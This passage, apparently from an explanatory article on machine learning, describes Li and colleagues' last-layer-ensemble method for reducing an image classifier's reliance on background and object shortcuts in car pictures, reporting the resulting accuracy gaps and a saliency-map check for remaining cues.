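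Li and colleagues' own method, last layer ensemble, did better. It trains a separate final layer for each kind of altered picture, such as cars with swapped backgrounds or objects, and another layer that sets how much weight each one gets. The gaps fell to 2.1 points for the background, 2.7 for the object and 5.9 for both, and ordinary accuracy was 96.7%. The method doesn't need cue labels, but the developer has to know both cues to alter them. A developer who knew only about the background would need to compute new saliency maps after the repair and check whether the object beside the car had become more prominent.
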